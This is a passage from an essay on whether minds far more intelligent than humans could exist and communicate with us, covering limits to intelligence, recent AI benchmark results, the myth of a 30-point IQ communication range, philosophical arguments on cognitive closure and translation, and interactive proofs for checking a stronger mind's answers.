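Games are an exception because a program can produce its own data by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did this and needed only days to surpass what humans had learned about Go over many centuries. *Limits to Learning* warns against expecting the same elsewhere, since a program can't learn about the world just by playing against itself. It asks the reader to choose between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably learn more from the papers, but writing those papers also takes intelligence.

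Better reasoning can make up for some of the missing data. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Physicists had this decisive observation for 56 years before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A mind that explained it within a year would have saved 55 years without any new experiments. A better reasoner can also choose experiments that settle more questions, and a larger group of reasoners can run more experiments at once.

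The need for data rules out a mind that knows everything by pure thought and greatly reduces the value of thinking faster. But it does not imply that humans already learn nearly everything they could from the evidence they have.

### Can a limit exist far above us?

Walsh suggests that intelligence may have limits, much as the speed of light limits travel. He sees no reason to think these limits are either close to human intelligence or far above it. Progress could also slow down by itself. If each generation of machines adds half as much intelligence as the last one did, starting from a gain of 50%, intelligence will never double.

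Walsh adds an argument from the difficulty of problems. For some problems, every known method takes twice as many steps for each item added, so $n$ items take $2^n$ steps. A computer a million times as fast can then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. A better method can help far more than speed. One that took $n^3$ steps would solve a problem with 60 items in 216,000 steps instead of about $10^{18}$. For many problems no such method may exist, though he acknowledges that these limits mostly concern the worst cases and that approximate methods often do well in practice.

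Despite these arguments, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He was arguing only against the idea that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

Hutter explains how intelligence could have an upper bound far above the human level. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, the most intelligent player would be one that never lost. Any bright child can reach that level, and nothing can exceed it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to work through every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best, but there are too many continuations for any realistic computer to do this. Players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it, and the existence of a perfect strategy does not show how close the best human is to it.

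People have misjudged how far play can improve beyond the best humans of their time. In the 1920s the world chess champion José Raúl Capablanca feared that the best players had nearly exhausted the game, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces. Today's strongest programs are rated about 700 points above the best human in history. By the usual rating formula, such a program would score about 98% against that player, although the two ratings come from separate pools of players and are only roughly comparable.

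Some chess endings also show how speed and memory can produce what looks like superior reasoning. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces by brute force, listing them all and working backwards from checkmate. In one of these endings, the quickest forced win takes more than 500 moves, most of which make no sense to grandmasters.

With Shane Legg, Hutter has defined a measure of intelligence that covers every computable environment instead of one game:

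$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but a series of increasingly capable agents could approach its score.

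We don't know where humans fall on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but says he cannot rule it out. Our position also depends on the programming language used to measure $K$, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can rank agents almost arbitrarily. The measure therefore shows that an upper bound is coherent, but we cannot use it to determine how far below that bound we are.

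A small gain near the bound can also matter a lot. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about once in 23,000 attempts. One that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. The second agent's accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher, but in practice it can do a kind of work that the first cannot.

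Ord (2026) discusses this problem of scale in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its progress is steady when measured by rating but exponential when measured by the odds of winning. General intelligence has no agreed scale either, so "just below the limit" has no fixed meaning.

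In August 2026, Ord named six kinds of ceiling that could stop the progress of AI systems that help to build their successors. The same ceilings are also useful for considering whether minds of any kind could far exceed the human range.

| Ceiling on | What sets it | Does it apply to every mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and cannot predict some chaotic events | Yes |
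| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and spreading beyond it is slow | Yes, but minds with more resources can go further |
| Hardware | The best silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows | No |
| Algorithms | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | No |
| Training data | Much knowledge is hard to put into words or to record | Only to minds that lack the same data |
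| The starting point | Flaws in the first system may stop progress early | No |

The limits on primate brains belong mostly in the lower rows. Noisy axons limit one kind of hardware, and evolution's inability to redesign a brain from scratch is a limit set by the starting point. Miles's two ceilings, which depend on how groups hold together and on selection ending, also concern how a lineage develops. We expect other minds to have ceilings too, but we have no reason to expect them at the same level of intelligence.

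This is also the best answer to Walsh's even-handed doubt. If there are many kinds of limit, and each depends on how a mind works, it would be a coincidence for all of them to lie just above the level humans happened to reach. Only a limit on intelligence itself could hold all minds to the same level, and the known limits of that kind, such as the need for experiments, do not seem to prevent minds from exceeding the human level.

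### What current AI systems can and cannot do

Artificial systems provide some direct evidence, though their abilities are very uneven. Tier 4, the hardest part of the research institute Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

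ARC-AGI-3, from a foundation that Chollet helped start, comes closer to testing intelligence as he sees it, which is how efficiently a mind learns. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the games. The best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

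Machines have the clearest advantage in speed, memory and the number of copies that can run. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each was trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Results like the FrontierMath score show that systems with these advantages can now also reason very well in at least one field. But people wrote the problems and know the answers, so solving them is not evidence of reasoning that no human could follow.

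The games show that a system can be far ahead of most people in mathematics and still behind them at learning something new. Ord warns that even a system with an unlimited score on a narrow measure might not be more capable than a human in every area, because it could lack abilities that nobody was testing. For now, whether Astra is more intelligent than a person depends on which abilities we count.

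Part of Astra's shortfall in the games may have come from memory. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with different software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model. If those features made the difference, better use of memory raised a clearly subhuman score to an almost perfect one. Deutsch could take this as support, since what looked like a gap in understanding would have been a gap in memory. But it would also show that a difference in memory alone can greatly change performance. Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, so the remaining gap is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

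## Whether people with very different IQs fail to understand each other

A mind far more intelligent than ours might be unable to explain its reasoning to us. Many people believe that a milder form of this problem already exists between humans, and that two people cannot have a real conversation if their IQs differ by more than about 30 points, a figure that does not come from any measurement.

### Where the 30 points came from

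The popular version credits the psychologist Leta Hollingworth with discovering a "communication range" of two standard deviations, or 30 points, on either side of a person's own IQ. Neuroskeptic found this version on Quora and, in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* (2017), traced the phrase to Grady Towers's essay *The Outsiders* (1987). Towers, a member of several high-IQ societies but not a psychologist, published the essay in the journal of one of those societies.

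Towers took the number from a remark about leadership. Hollingworth (1942), in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, suggested that a child who leads other children must be more intelligent than they are, but not too much more, and that leadership generally fails when the gap exceeds about 30 points. Towers admits that Hollingworth never explicitly states a communication range. He infers one, as if a child who cannot lead others must also be unable to communicate with them, but people can understand someone without wanting to follow them.

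His quotation also makes her sound surer than she was. She began the remark with "Observation of children suggests", but his essay has "Observation shows" and leaves out her sentence about exceptions.

### What Hollingworth observed

In 23 years of searching in and around New York, Hollingworth found only 12 children with IQs of 180 or more. She knew them well, some for as long as 20 years. But she did not record the IQs of leaders and followers and compare gaps of 20, 30 and 40 points, so the figure of 30 points is an experienced observer's impression.

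Neuroskeptic objects that she was writing only about leadership. That is true of the remark about 30 points, but elsewhere she wrote about understanding. She describes a six-year-old with an IQ of 187 who tried to organise other children's games into long, complicated projects. He used words they did not know, and she says that he and the other children literally could not understand each other. When he tried to join children of about twelve, who were closer to his mental level, they rejected him as a baby, which a gap in intelligence cannot explain.

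Hollingworth's other figures do not fit a 30-point limit either. She thought that children with IQs between 125 and 155 were best placed to win other children's confidence, though many of them are more than 30 points above the average child. She described children as too intelligent for most people to understand only when their IQs reached about 170, which is 70 points above average. She expected even this difficulty to ease with age, as people became free to choose their company.

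Her IQs were also on a different scale from modern ones. A modern IQ is a rank, but hers compared a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, with the child's real age:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{real age}}.$$

On this scale, two eight-year-olds whose IQs differ by 30 points differ by 2.4 years in mental age. An IQ gap between adults can't be converted this way, so even a well-tested rule about her children might not apply to adults.

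The scale also changes how we should read her best counterexample. An eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180 ran for class president in a senior high school, where his classmates were about 16. A rival's supporter said they did not want a president in knee pants. The boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington, who was wearing knee pants too, and won by a large majority. Hollingworth treats this as a rare exception to her rule. But the boy's mental age was nearly 20, and a 16-year-old with that mental age would have an IQ of 124. If his classmates were average, his advantage over them was closer to 24 points than to 80. He may therefore not have been an exception, though mental ages above the middle teens are rough extrapolations.

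### Simonton's model of influence

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a mathematical theory of how intelligence affects a person's influence in a group. Antonakis, House and Simonton explained and tested it in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). In this theory, a more intelligent leader solves problems better and has fewer able rivals, but is harder for the group to understand.

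Suppose that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve and that the leader is $z$ standard deviations above the group's average. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of the group below that level. Simonton assumes that people accept guidance from someone more intelligent than themselves, but can follow only a person who is at most one standard deviation above them. The share who meet both conditions is $\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)$. The share who are more intelligent than the leader, and so likely to criticise, is $1 - \Phi(z)$. Influence is the difference between the two shares:

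$$I(z) = \Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1) - \bigl(1 - \Phi(z)\bigr).$$

| Leader's distance above the group average | Members who accept and can follow | Members who may criticise | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 0.5 SD | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 SD | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 2 SD | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 SD | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

To find the exact peak, we set the derivative to zero. This gives $2\varphi(z) = \varphi(z-1)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, and therefore

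$$z^* = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2 \approx 1.19.$$

The best leader has an IQ about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points, above the group's average. The most general version of the theory applies this to groups with different averages, so a leader who is too clever for one group may be ideal for another. The best gap also depends on what the group needs, and falls to about half a standard deviation in a group that mainly wants emotional support.

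The limit of one standard deviation on understanding is an assumption, and it is only half as wide as the range that Towers proposed. If we replace it with a limit of $c$ standard deviations, the peak moves to

$$z^* = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{c}.$$

With Towers's limit of two standard deviations, the best leader would be 1.35 standard deviations above the group instead of 1.19, a difference of about two IQ points. So even if researchers found the peak exactly where Simonton predicted, they would learn very little about how large an IQ gap can be before people fail to understand each other.

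The theory also assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say. Simonton reasoned that less intelligent members would find simplification condescending and more intelligent members would find it unsophisticated. That may be true of a speech to a mixed audience, but in private conversation people routinely adjust to their listener.

### Testing the model on managers

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight coworkers anonymously rated each manager's leadership. These raters were mainly subordinates, but also included colleagues and the manager's boss. Only 171 of the managers took the 12-minute intelligence test.

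After adjusting for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the team found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The pattern appeared in eight of the ten kinds of behaviour that people expect of good leaders, such as inspiring others or setting a strategy. The team had also predicted that managers with very high or very low IQs would be rated as showing the most bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but found no such effect.

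The theory had predicted a peak at 124. The team got this figure by adding the 18 points to an average IQ of 106, which they assumed because they did not test the followers' intelligence. The peak they found was about 14 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, above the assumed average, and the difference from the prediction was within the margin of error.

The results provide little evidence about gaps of 30 points. Judging by the average and spread of the managers' scores, only about four of the 171 were that far above their assumed followers. The team also fitted a parabola, which always falls after its peak, so the curve could show a fall even if ratings really stopped rising at 120 and stayed flat.

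The ratings also measured how the managers seemed to other people, which can differ a lot from how well they led. Antonakis and colleagues report that historians' ratings of American presidents correlate at 0.55 with estimates of their intelligence, but that the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins.

### Does high ability do harm in general?

In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for drawbacks of high ability in four long-running studies, with 48,558 participants in total, in the United States and Britain. They compared test scores from youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the differences between people, and they found no score above which more ability became harmful.

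This result and the study of managers could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Simonton's theory concerns the gap between a person's IQ and that of one particular group, while Brown and colleagues measured how people's whole lives went. A manager with an IQ of 135 might get poor ratings from a team that averages 105 and good ones from a team that averages 120. If very intelligent people tend to end up in teams like the latter, high ability will do little harm overall.

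If IQs are assigned by rank, only about 65 people in these samples should have had IQs above 145, so the study is much weaker evidence about people in that range. It also didn't measure whether anyone understood what the high scorers said.

### Being understood

There seems to be no published experiment in which people are paired by IQ, one explains something and the other is tested on what they understood. We can still estimate how often two people's IQs would differ by more than a 30-point limit. If IQs follow a bell curve, the gap between two strangers will exceed 30 points about 16% of the time. The IQs of brothers and sisters correlate at about 0.5, so they differ less, but about one pair in 22 should still exceed the limit. Errors in testing would account for some of these gaps. Even so, if communication broke down completely at 30 points, many families would have two children who could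 not talk to each other, and people would have noticed this.

The claim is more plausible if it is only about "genuine" communication, the kind that involves difficult ideas. But a defender would then have to say which ideas count and why 30 points is the limit for them. We would expect people to be able to discuss a recipe across a larger IQ gap than quantum theory.

Research on teaching gives some support to the idea that a difference in intelligence makes explanation harder. In a 2016 study of Swedish schools, Erik Grönqvist and Jonas Vlachos found that teachers' cognitive ability made almost no difference to pupils' average results, but that more able teachers widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Weak pupils may have found these teachers harder to follow, or the teachers may have aimed their lessons at the strongest pupils. The study does not identify a difference in ability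 at which teaching stops working.

Hollingworth describes a more successful case from a class where every child had an IQ above 130. The children were discussing radium, and a nine-year-old with an exceptionally high score explained that a metal is malleable and ductile, while a stone is not. The others listened and understood him.

People can also understand each other and still work together badly. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of volunteers to decide which of two brief displays contained a slightly brighter patch, and to talk it over when they disagreed. Pairs with similar skill did better together than their better member did alone. When one person was much less accurate, the pair did worse than its better member, probably because they treated each other's confidence as equally reliable. The task tested eyesight, not intelligence, but the result suggests that when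 people of unequal ability talk, the abler person may be perfectly clear and still fail to convince the other.

### Being liked and sharing interests

Towers did have data suggesting that very intelligent people are less well adjusted, from a study by the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed people with childhood IQs of about 140 or more. From the averages and spreads that Terman published, Towers estimated that 13% of the men who scored lowest on an adult verbal test were maladjusted, compared with 45% of those who scored highest.

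This broad category included people whom Terman's team thought noticeably odd, and anyone who had ever had a breakdown, even if they had fully recovered. Nearly everyone in the study was far above average, so it could not show how they compared with ordinary people. In 2022 Camille Williams and colleagues made that comparison using UK Biobank volunteers, about 16,000 of whom had scored at least two standard deviations above average. These high scorers were less likely to be socially isolated than people of average intelligence, and no more likely to have mental disorders. If the 30-point limit were real, someone with an IQ of 130 would be unable to talk to half the population, and we would expect high scorers to be lonelier. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general public, and few of them would have scored as high as Hollingworth's children, so people with the very highest IQs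 may still be isolated.

Differences in interests may matter more than differences in understanding. A seven-year-old with an IQ of 178 came home in tears because his classmates refused to read the books he had brought them. They might have understood the stories if they had wanted to read them. Hollingworth recommended chess and checkers for such children because people of very different ages can enjoy them together.

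Friends tend to have similar IQs, as Brian Boutwell and colleagues found in 2017 among preadolescent best friends. Schools and neighbourhoods bring similar children together, and children choose friends who like the same things, so friends could have similar IQs even if children with very different IQs can understand each other.

### Why larger gaps are a different question

The popular claim is partly reasonable, because a large difference in intelligence can make explanation slower, shared interests rarer and leadership harder to accept. These difficulties probably grow gradually as the difference widens, and they depend on the subject, the people and how much effort those people make. No study supports the idea that understanding suddenly breaks down at a difference of 30 points.

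However, we cannot conclude that people would understand a mind of any intelligence. A person with an IQ of 100 and a person with an IQ of 130 both learned a language as small children, have the same kind of brain and need many of the same things. When one doesn't understand the other, they can usually find a simpler word or a familiar example. But chimpanzees raised in human homes never acquired a full language, so some differences between minds do block communication. We cannot learn from research on humans how large such a difference has to be, because no two people it compares differ by that much.

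The imagined child 30 standard deviations above us would be 15 times as far away as the popular limit, and the scale has no clear meaning at that distance. Simonton's formula would give such a child no influence, but only because it assumes that nobody can follow a person more than one standard deviation above them and that the leader never simplifies. A far more intelligent mind might be much better than we are at finding simple explanations, or it might have ideas that no simple explanation could convey. Managers' ratings are not evidence for either possibility.

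## What a far more intelligent mind could and could not convey

Suppose a mind far more intelligent than ours tells us that a certain molecule will cure malaria, and we ask why. The explanation might depend on a concept we cannot form. It might have more interacting parts than we can keep in mind at once, or more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. We might follow every step and still be unable to check whether the explanation is true. Or the mind might mean something by "cure" that we would never guess, because it shares too little of our life to know what sick people want.

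A notebook helps a reader with a poor memory but does not teach her a concept she lacks. A teacher who can explain the concept still cannot make her live longer. We may also be able to use a message without understanding it. If it describes a molecule, for example, we could give the molecule to patients and see whether they recover. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

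### Knowing what the words refer to

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He held that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in. A grocer handed a slip marked "five red apples" knows what to do because he knows what shops are for. A lion doesn't share that activity, and we don't share the activities that would give a lion's words their meaning.

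Lions may be a poor example of a speaker we could not understand. They eat, get tired, fight and look after their young, as we do, so we could probably work out their words for meat and danger. We would have more trouble with a speaker whose words were about activities with no counterpart in human life.

Apes have this kind of trouble with human pointing. In a common experiment, someone hides food in one of several containers, and a helper points to the right one. Most children choose correctly soon after their first birthday. Chimpanzees often look where the finger points and then choose more or less at random. In 2004 Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello had a person try but fail to reach the container, as if he wanted the food for himself. The gesture looked similar, but the chimpanzees did much better. Tomasello thinks this is because chimpanzees understand what others want but do not expect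 anyone to help them find food, so a helpful gesture means nothing to them.

David Leavens and other critics object that such experiments compare children from families with apes from institutions. Apes that grew up in close contact with people do better, and so do dogs, which are not generally considered more intelligent than chimpanzees. Whichever explanation is right, understanding a pointing finger seems to depend more on living with people who point than on general intelligence. A far more intelligent mind could therefore overcome much of this difficulty by learning how we live. It would then know what we mean by "cure", though we might still not understand its words for its own concerns.

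### Truths that may be closed to us

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, yet electrons are real, and McGinn sees no reason why we should be able to grasp everything that is real. Most closure is relative, which means that other minds could solve the problem, as humans can do arithmetic that armadillos cannot. Closure would be absolute only if no possible mind could solve the problem.

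McGinn thinks humans cannot grasp how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it, but argues that we have no way to arrive at P. When we introspect, we do not observe how our experiences depend on the brain, and when we examine a brain, we perceive only things in space, such as cells and their activity. He thinks we form concepts of things we do not perceive by extending what we do perceive, as when we imagine a molecule as a very small object. Explaining what we observe in a brain requires only more physical concepts, so we never arrive at P.

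The last step is the weakest. Physicists have used mathematics to form concepts, such as the quantum state of a particle, that resemble nothing anyone has perceived. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and even suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might find the problem easy. But if we already form some concepts this way, he has to explain why P could not be one of them.

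He also says that more general intelligence would not help. He thinks our descendants will remain baffled, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. If he is right, a mind could be far ahead of us at mathematics, planning and science and still have nothing to tell us about this question. We would have to ask a mind that forms its concepts differently, which might be no better than we are at anything else.

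Even if we could never discover what explains consciousness, a far more intelligent mind might be able to tell us. McGinn briefly imagines God offering us P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, "on a plate". He thinks we would then stop finding consciousness mysterious, but he regards the gift as impossible. His arguments mostly concern what we could discover for ourselves. Few people could have discovered the electron, yet most can learn about it from a teacher. McGinn needs to show that we could not understand P even with a good teacher, just as a monkey could not understand the electron. Our failure to discover P would not be enough to show this.

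Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two ways of failing to understand something. We might be unable to produce or state the true theory at all, or we might have it but never get an intuitive sense of why it is true. They think that McGinn's evidence, such as his descriptions of spinning heads and bizarre theories, supports only the second. Their criticism fits those passages, which come from a later book, better than it fits his 1989 argument, which is about what concepts we could ever acquire.

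Their distinction is still useful for judging what a superior mind could convey. Quantum mechanics is already close to being a theory that we have but do not intuitively grasp. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) describes the "shut up and calculate" attitude, common among physicists who use the theory without expecting to understand it any further. A more intelligent mind might likewise give us equations that predict, from the state of any brain, what its owner is experiencing. Doctors could use them to find out whether an unresponsive patient was conscious. McGinn could fairly say that we still did not know why brains produce experiences, but we would have learned a large part of what the mind had to convey.

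Boudry and Vlerick went further in *The end of science?* (2020), written with Taner Edis. People extend their minds with writing, instruments, computers and other people, and can combine these aids with no fixed limit. The three therefore ask anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could do this, because nobody can list all the combinations. It would be just as unreasonable to ask the three for the combination that will solve each problem. Even the right combination would also help only a mind able to use it.

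There may well be truths that humans cannot grasp, but nobody has shown that any particular truth is one of them. A convincing example would be hard to give because we could refer to such a truth, as McGinn does when he calls it P, but not understand it.

### Could a whole way of thinking be untranslatable?

McGinn's view allows for minds that share most of our concepts and have a few that we lack. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the more extreme idea of a mind whose concepts have nothing in common with ours makes no sense.

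Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that we can translate into one another, so a totally alien scheme would belong to a language from which we could translate nothing significant. Some philosophers say that what makes something a language is that it organises the world or our experience. Davidson replies that one can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. If we can say which things the aliens are arranging, we share enough with them to begin translating. Others say that a language has to fit the evidence. Davidson argues that a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

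Davidson thinks we cannot understand this description, because we can understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true only by translating it. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which already translates it.

Davidson adds that we can work out what other people's words mean only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, and calls it a yawl, which is a slightly different kind. We take him to be using the word "yawl" differently from us, not to have misjudged where the mast is. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs.

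*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) contends that this conclusion rests on an equivocation, and that there could be alternative schemes even if there are no untranslatable languages. A more direct problem for the question of superior minds is that Davidson says in passing that he will neglect asymmetries, and a large gap in intelligence would be one. A mind far above us might be able to translate everything we say into its own language, while we could translate only some of what it says.

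Thomas Nagel made a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that people with a permanent mental age of nine could not understand general relativity, but the theory would still be true if everyone were like them. Similarly, there could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds that of those people.

Davidson considers a chain of translators in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that if a Saturnian told us this, we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. That doubt would be sensible at a first meeting. But if the Saturnian had already told us 10,000 surprising things, and we had checked them all and found them true, then by Davidson's own rule of counting speakers right in most matters, we should believe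 the Saturnian about Plutonian too.

His argument is much stronger when applied to a mind with which we share nothing. We would have as little reason to call its signals a language as to call the noise of a river one. But he accepts that we can make sense of local failures in translation when most of the rest succeeds. If we understood nine tenths of what a mind told us, we would have good reason to think the remaining tenth meant something too.

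Stanisław Lem imagined such a conversation in his story "Golem XIV". Golem, a military supercomputer, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. It describes levels of mind separated by zones of silence, and it can talk to people only by leaving out most of what it can think. A more advanced machine does not talk to people at all, and Golem eventually stops too. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real minds, but it coherently depicts a possibility that Davidson's argument leaves open.

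### Explanations that take too long

Deutsch's view that humans can explain anything explicable implies that we could learn every explanation, given enough time and memory. Notes can replace some of the memory, but using them takes time. If a theory has fifty ideas that interact in pairs, considering all 1,225 pairs at one a minute takes about 20 hours. If the ideas interact in groups of ten, there are about 10 billion groups, and considering them at the same rate takes some 19,500 years without a break.

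A good teacher can often shorten the work of learning something by supplying better concepts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master correctly placed about 16 pieces and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. Years of play had taught him to remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, but his memory for pieces in general was not unusual. Similarly, an explanation that looks impossibly complicated to us might become manageable once we had learned the right concepts.

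Some explanations may not be shortened like this. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some theorems have enormously long proofs from one set of axioms and short ones from a stronger set. A more intelligent mind could offer us the stronger axioms, but we would have to decide whether to believe them.

It is unclear whether an explanation that takes a thousand years to follow counts as communicated. At 250 words a minute for eight hours every day, it would be about 44 billion words long, and one person could read a twentieth of it in fifty years. Twenty people could read it in succession, each leaving a summary for the next, but the last would understand only the final part and have to trust the summaries for the rest.

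Most mathematicians would say that the classification of finite simple groups is a known theorem, though probably nobody has checked every page of its proof. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. In the same way, a thousand-year explanation could give a community good reason to accept a conclusion even though no member ever understood the whole explanation. Deutsch can count this as success because his claim is about what people can achieve in principle, but someone who wanted to understand the reason for herself would be right to call it a failure.

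We may also have too little time to understand an explanation. Hossenfelder observes that a problem we cannot solve in a limited time may become one we cannot solve at all, since we may need the solution to preserve the conditions in which people can work on problems. If an asteroid will arrive in fifty years, an explanation of how to deflect it that takes a thousand years to follow would come too late. We would do better to ask for instructions and some way of checking them.

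### Checking an answer without understanding it

Checking a result can be far easier than discovering it. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in 1903 without saying a word. He worked out $2^{67}-1$ on one side of the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other, and got the same number. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can multiply could check them without knowing how he found them.

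For many true statements, we know of no such short piece of evidence. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if we can rename the dots of one so that its lines match those of the other. A mind can show us that two graphs are the same by giving us the renaming. It is harder to show that they differ. With 50 dots there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible renamings, too many for us to check that each one fails.

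In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a way to check this by asking questions. We secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffle the names of its dots and show the result to the more powerful mind. Then we ask which graph we started from. If the graphs really differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful mind can always tell which. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even an unlimited intelligence can only guess. The chance that a bluffer survives $k$ rounds is

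$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which for 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576. The method works only if our choices are random and the other mind cannot see them. An onlooker might not be convinced, since we could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

We would be almost certain that the graphs differ without knowing where they differ. The same method works for a missing sense. A person who cannot tell red from green holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If she is right 20 times in a row, he has excellent evidence of a difference he cannot see. Even if our minds are closed to a property, we may still be able to confirm that another mind can detect it.

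Computer scientists have worked out how far such questioning can go. They call the class of yes-or-no questions that we can settle in this way IP, for "interactive proof". We may use random choices and a reasonable amount of time, which means an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The mind we question may have unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the two classes are the same:

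$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}.$$

One example is the board game Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Working out who would win from a given position on a large board could take longer than the age of the universe, but a mind that knew the answer could convince us of it by answering a feasible number of our questions.

The proof turns such claims into claims about long sums and catches a liar by asking about random values. For example, suppose $g(x,y) = 2x + 3xy$, and a liar claims that the values of $g$ add up to 8 when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The true total is $0 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 7$. We ask the liar to add the two cases of $y$ and send the resulting formula in $x$. The true formula is $7x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so sending it would expose the lie. The liar has to send a different formula, such as $8x$. We then choose a random value for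 $x$, say 10, which commits the liar to 80 when the true value is 70.

Next we ask for the formula in $y$ when $x$ is 10. The true formula is $20 + 30y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 70. The liar needs them to add up to 80 and might send $25 + 30y$. We choose $y = 4$, and the liar's formula gives 145. We can work out $g(10,4)$ ourselves, and it is 140, so we have caught the lie. In the first round, the liar would have escaped only if we had happened to choose $x = 0$, where $7x$ and $8x$ agree. The real method draws from such a large range of numbers that this is very unlikely in any round. With 300 variables, the full sum would have $2^{300}$ terms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but we would need only about 300 rounds.

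This result lets a weak mind check answers that it could never have found, but it covers only questions that we can state formally. It covers "Who wins this Hex position?" but not "Will this molecule cure malaria?", because the answer to the second depends on the human body and not just on definitions. We can test the molecule on patients, but we might not want to test a plan for reorganising society if we could not undo it. Even a mind far more intelligent than ours would have limited computing power, so it might not know the answers to the hardest formal questions.

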